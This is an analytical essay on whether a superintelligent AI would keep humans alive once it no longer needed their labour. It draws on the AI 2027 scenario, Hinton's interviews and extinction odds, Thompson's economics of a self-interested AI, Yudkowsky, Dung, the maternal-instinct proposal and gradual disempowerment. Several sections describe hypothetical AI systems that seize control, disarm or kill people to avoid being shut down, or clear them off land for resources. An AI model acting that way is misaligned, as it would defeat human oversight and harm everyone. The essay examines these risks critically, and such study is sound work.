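AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, has AI keeping people around for the shortest time, about two and a half years. People lose their last plausible chance of controlling AI at the end of 2027. During 2028, a superintelligence directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. People realise in 2029 that they are obsolete, and in mid-2030 the AI kills them with biological weapons.

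A million robots a month is 24 times Epoch AI's current ceiling for humanoid production, although the scenario includes many kinds of robot. In the scenario, superintelligence reaches that rate by redesigning the machines and converting existing factories, much as governments converted car plants during the Second World War. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive so soon, or that it could remove the physical bottlenecks so quickly, has no reason to accept the dates that follow.

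The forecasters have since revised parts of their timetable. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

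Stretching the whole scenario to match the revised forecasts would move its ending from mid-2030 to 2031 or 2032. But those forecasts are about coding and general intelligence, and give no date for AI that can do without human labour. Progress in software is only indirect evidence about hardware such as robotic hands, gearboxes and gas turbines. Cotra's estimate of ten years looks optimistic given present robotics, but Lee's estimate of fifty relies heavily on the record of past robots, which had far less capable software.

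It might be hard to tell when AI stops needing people, even as it happens. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of a job while companies still hire people to carry the parts, unload the truck or fix the robot. Cotra foresees a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do odd tasks along the supply chain, and nobody can be sure how replaceable the remaining workers are.

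## Whether it would keep people once it could do without them

"After that, maybe not" leaves at least three futures open. People might die out. They might survive without control, living where and how the machines allowed. Or they might survive in good conditions, whether or not they had any say in running the world.

People could survive without control and still live badly. In *Godfather of AI*, a June 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you're not the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". More than twenty billion chickens are alive at any time because people want their eggs and meat, and most live in conditions nobody would choose. If people stopped wanting either, farmers would stop breeding chickens, even if they bore them no ill will.

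The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished loss of control from death in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a series Hinton organises in Toronto. As Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people are powerless to stop them. He called that terrible in itself, and also thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep their environment habitable.

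Hinton mentioned the power stations again at least twice in 2025. In the June podcast, he said that an AI that took over would need people for a while to run them and "to design better analog machines" for the job. In a July conference interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he suggested that digital intelligences might make "analogue things like us" to keep the stations running, "but after that, they don't need us".

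These versions add that the dependence would end once something else did the work. They also refer to needing people, whereas the 2023 remark referred to keeping them. Most people who keep a dog don't need one, so it would take a further argument to show that an AI that stopped needing people would stop keeping them.

### Harm without hatred

People and machines both need land and energy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are mainly concerned that a superintelligence might harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by consuming resources they need, even if it isn't hostile to them. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without any malice towards ants.

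A rough calculation shows how a system could make the planet much hotter without wanting anything from people. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. If industry doubled six times and its energy use grew in proportion, it would use about 1,300 terawatts. That would take six years at the one-year doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar estimated for an economy of robots. If reactors supplied the power, the waste heat would come to about 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is close to the warming effect of everything people have done to the climate since 1750. This is only an illustration, since machines might become more efficient or move some of their industry into space.

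As Bengio and colleagues pointed out, people would also be a threat to the system for as long as they could switch it off, and they might build a rival with different goals. Rendall and colleagues compare this to a security dilemma, in which two states arm because each fears the other. People might fear that the AI was about to gain power over them, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

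The threat of being shut down mainly gives an AI system a reason to take power away from people. That threat fades once nobody can hurt the system. Disarming people might then be enough, though killing them might take less effort. Competition for land and energy would get worse as machine industry grew, and would give the system a reason to displace even harmless people.

### The reply from trade

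Economists have long argued that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. Suppose that in a day a machine can either solve 100 engineering problems or refine ten tonnes of zinc, while a crew of people can either solve one problem or refine one tonne. The machine gives up ten solved problems for each tonne it refines, while the crew gives up only one, so the crew has what economists call a comparative advantage in zinc. Both sides gain if the machine solves more than one but fewer than ten problems for the crew in exchange for each tonne.

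This shows that a mutually profitable price exists, but not that people could live on it or that buying from them is the best use of the land they occupy. Suppose a person's output is worth 5 and their upkeep costs 2, so keeping them yields 3. If machines could make 20 from the same land and energy, after their own costs, keeping the person would mean giving up 20 to get 3, even though the person works as well as before.

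Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. Their numbers fell because tractors and lorries had become a better use of the money and pasture, even though horses could pull as well as before.

Unlike horses, people can own land. In the illustration, an owner could rent out the land for nearly 20 and live very well on the rent without working. So trade could protect people even after their labour had lost its value, provided they owned something the machines could use and somebody enforced their ownership. But many people own very little, and a system that had already taken control would not have to pay rent.

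In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks whether a superintelligence would take everything if nobody could enforce ownership. He grants most of the pessimists' premises, assuming that it gives no weight to human welfare, wants resources that people hold (zinc, in his example), and may be too strong for any government to punish.

If several such systems competed, people could flee from the greediest, so each would have a reason to take less. If one system had a monopoly and people had nowhere to go, it would still have to choose between robbing them and taxing them. Robbery brings in more at first, but people who have lost everything are less able to produce more and have less reason to. Suppose that robbery brings in 100 units of zinc in the first year and 10 a year after that, while a tax brings in 60 every year. By the end of the second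 year, the tax has raised 120 units and robbery 110, and the gap keeps growing. With these invented numbers, taxation is the better choice under Thompson's formula for any system that values next year's zinc at 45% or more of this year's.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. On this view, the immortality that Hinton joked about at EmTech would be a reason for restraint. Thompson accepts that his "rational autocrat" might still enslave people, and argues that it would then provide them with food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised their output.

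Thompson also considers a system with only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing no more than they needed to live on. Since the system can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced yet, it might do better to pay for it in advance. He took this idea from research on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People would have to withhold their work collectively, which is the same difficulty that a strike by power station workers would face.

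Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor escape it, and the system is also impatient. This usefully corrects the view that a powerful misaligned system would obviously destroy everyone, but his argument assumes throughout that the system wants what people produce.

His monopolist can trade, steal or tax, but it can't clear people off the land and put machines there. If it could, its patience would no longer protect people. Suppose clearing the land brought in nothing in the first year and 200 a year after that. With the same numbers as before, every system patient enough to prefer taxing people to robbing them would prefer clearing the land to either.

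Thompson briefly discusses self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He thinks a system that didn't rely on human inputs would have little reason to steal, and that people might be able to bribe it to limit any incidental damage it did to them. However, a system with no use for human workers could still want the land they live on. It is also unclear what people could offer a system that wanted nothing they made, or who would enforce the bargain. The model gives good reasons to expect that people would survive while their work was wanted, which is Hinton's "for a while", but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen afterward.

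### The reply from care

If people had nothing to sell, they would depend on what the system wanted. Hinton has come to think that the only thing worth working on is how to make sure it never wants to get rid of them. In the June 2025 podcast, he suggested that a superintelligence that decided to do so would probably use a virus. Moments later he said that there were so many possible methods that it was "not worth speculating about", since nobody could stop such a system once it wanted to do it.

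An AI might keep people even if it cared about them only slightly. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, replied to this argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. He pointed out that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that its owner doesn't give $77 to every stranger who would like it. Yudkowsky is right that a system would need a reason to give up even a tiny amount. But slight concern for people might be reason enough, at least once the system could reach resources beyond the Earth. Before then, leaving people the land and energy they need would be a much larger sacrifice.

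Some philosophers think a superintelligence would care about people because it would be intelligent enough to discover what is morally right. Leonard Dung disputes this in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024). He rejects the argument that intelligence can't be separated from skill at moral reasoning. He also rejects an argument that combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. Dung argues that internalism doesn't imply that a superintelligence would act morally. A system could predict very well what people call wrong without making moral judgements of its own, and even if it made them, its other motives could be stronger.

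Even a moral superintelligence might not keep people. If it cared impartially about the welfare of every being, and could support twenty happy digital minds with the resources that one person uses, it would have a reason to replace people, just as it had a reason to replace human workers with machines that used fewer resources. People who hope for a moral machine usually also want it to favour humans.

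In September 2026 Hinton gave an example of the gap between understanding people and caring about them. Ma reports that he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and therefore probably hadn't meant it to get rid of them. This is reassuring only if the system aims to do what people intended. Hinton said that present systems were mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they had been given, and that people might be safer if their well-being were the main concern instead.

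His best-known proposal for bringing this about is to give AI something like a mother's concern for her baby. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He thought that most such systems wouldn't want to remove the maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is a clever use of instrumental convergence, because a system's tendency to protect its goals, which is dangerous when the goals are bad, would also help to preserve good ones.

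The difficulty is giving AI the maternal instinct. Hinton had made the comparison on the podcast in June, saying that evolution had "put a lot of work into" the bond and mentioning hormones and the unbearable sound of a baby crying. His host, Steven Bartlett, objected that not all mothers respond this way. Hinton agreed and said that bad things happen when they don't. He also said that it wasn't clear anyone could make AI not want to hurt people and that trying might be hopeless, but that it would be crazy to go extinct because nobody had bothered to try.

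Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same Las Vegas conference, told CNN that Hinton's proposal was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserved people's dignity and agency. Her objection would stand even if the AI Hinton proposed could be built. A baby can get its mother up in the night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or what it eats. Most parents expect their child to take over these decisions eventually, whereas people would never catch up with the AI looking after them.

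Hinton seems to accept much of this. In July 2025 he said he wanted the most powerful AI systems to be benevolent so that they could control malevolent ones, "because we won't be able to". According to Ma, Hinton said in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but that if it were much smarter than people, it would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". So even if his proposal succeeded, people might live well without being in charge.

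### Losing influence without a takeover

On the June podcast, Hinton also compared people and AI to a company's "very dumb" chief executive, probably the son of the previous one, and his very smart assistant. He suggests things, she makes them work, and he feels in control. Hinton called this the good scenario and said that in the bad one, the assistant wonders why they need him.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose their influence, and eventually even the means to meet their basic needs, without any AI system planning it. Companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to treat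 people well, and those that continue to rely on people may lose out to competitors that don't. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

In a small historical example, British coal miners lost much of their bargaining power because power stations could manage without them for long enough. In the winter of 1973–74 the miners stopped working overtime and then went on strike, and the government put much of industry on a three-day week to save electricity. It called an election in February and lost its majority, and the miners got a large pay rise. By the time they went on strike again in 1984, a different government had built up large stocks of coal at the power stations and could burn much more oil. The stations kept running,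 and the miners gave up after a year.

People have sources of influence other than their labour. They can vote and own shares, and many countries support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, though several other oil states have governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes and largely ignore what they want. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, so laws made before AI replaces most labour might protect people afterwards. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, police the streets and staff the ministries, and no country has yet tried to remain a democracy when it needed almost none of its citizens' labour.

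People could also use AI to defend their interests, if the systems did what ordinary users wanted. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest where the systems serve competing companies and governments. It doesn't depend on any system seeking power, so it would hold even if Hinton's argument about sub-goals failed. But it is weaker as an argument that humans would go extinct, since institutions that neglect people may still leave many of them alive.

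### Hinton's odds

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. On The Diary Of A CEO the following June, he said that he often gave 10 to 20% as the chance that AI would "wipe us out", but that this was "just gut". He thought LeCun was too optimistic and Yudkowsky too pessimistic, and he didn't know where to settle between them. In July 2025 an interviewer asked whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20% in the next twenty years. "More or less, yes," he said, confirming that he meant a 20% chance that everyone would die.

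Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton answered that he was pointing out a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang was right that the number wasn't grounded on science, since Hinton himself had called it a gut feeling. Hinton's bus comparison is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10%.

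None of these figures measures how likely people would be to survive once AI no longer needed them. Hinton could reach 20% by thinking that a takeover had a 20% chance and would certainly kill everyone, or that it had an 80% chance and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Someone who held the second view would expect people to lose control but probably survive.

Hinton remained pessimistic in November 2026. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports his view that people might turn out to have been better off without AI. Hinton also warned of a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. Later that month, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind, and he replied that there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence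 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it, but weren't putting nearly enough effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI.
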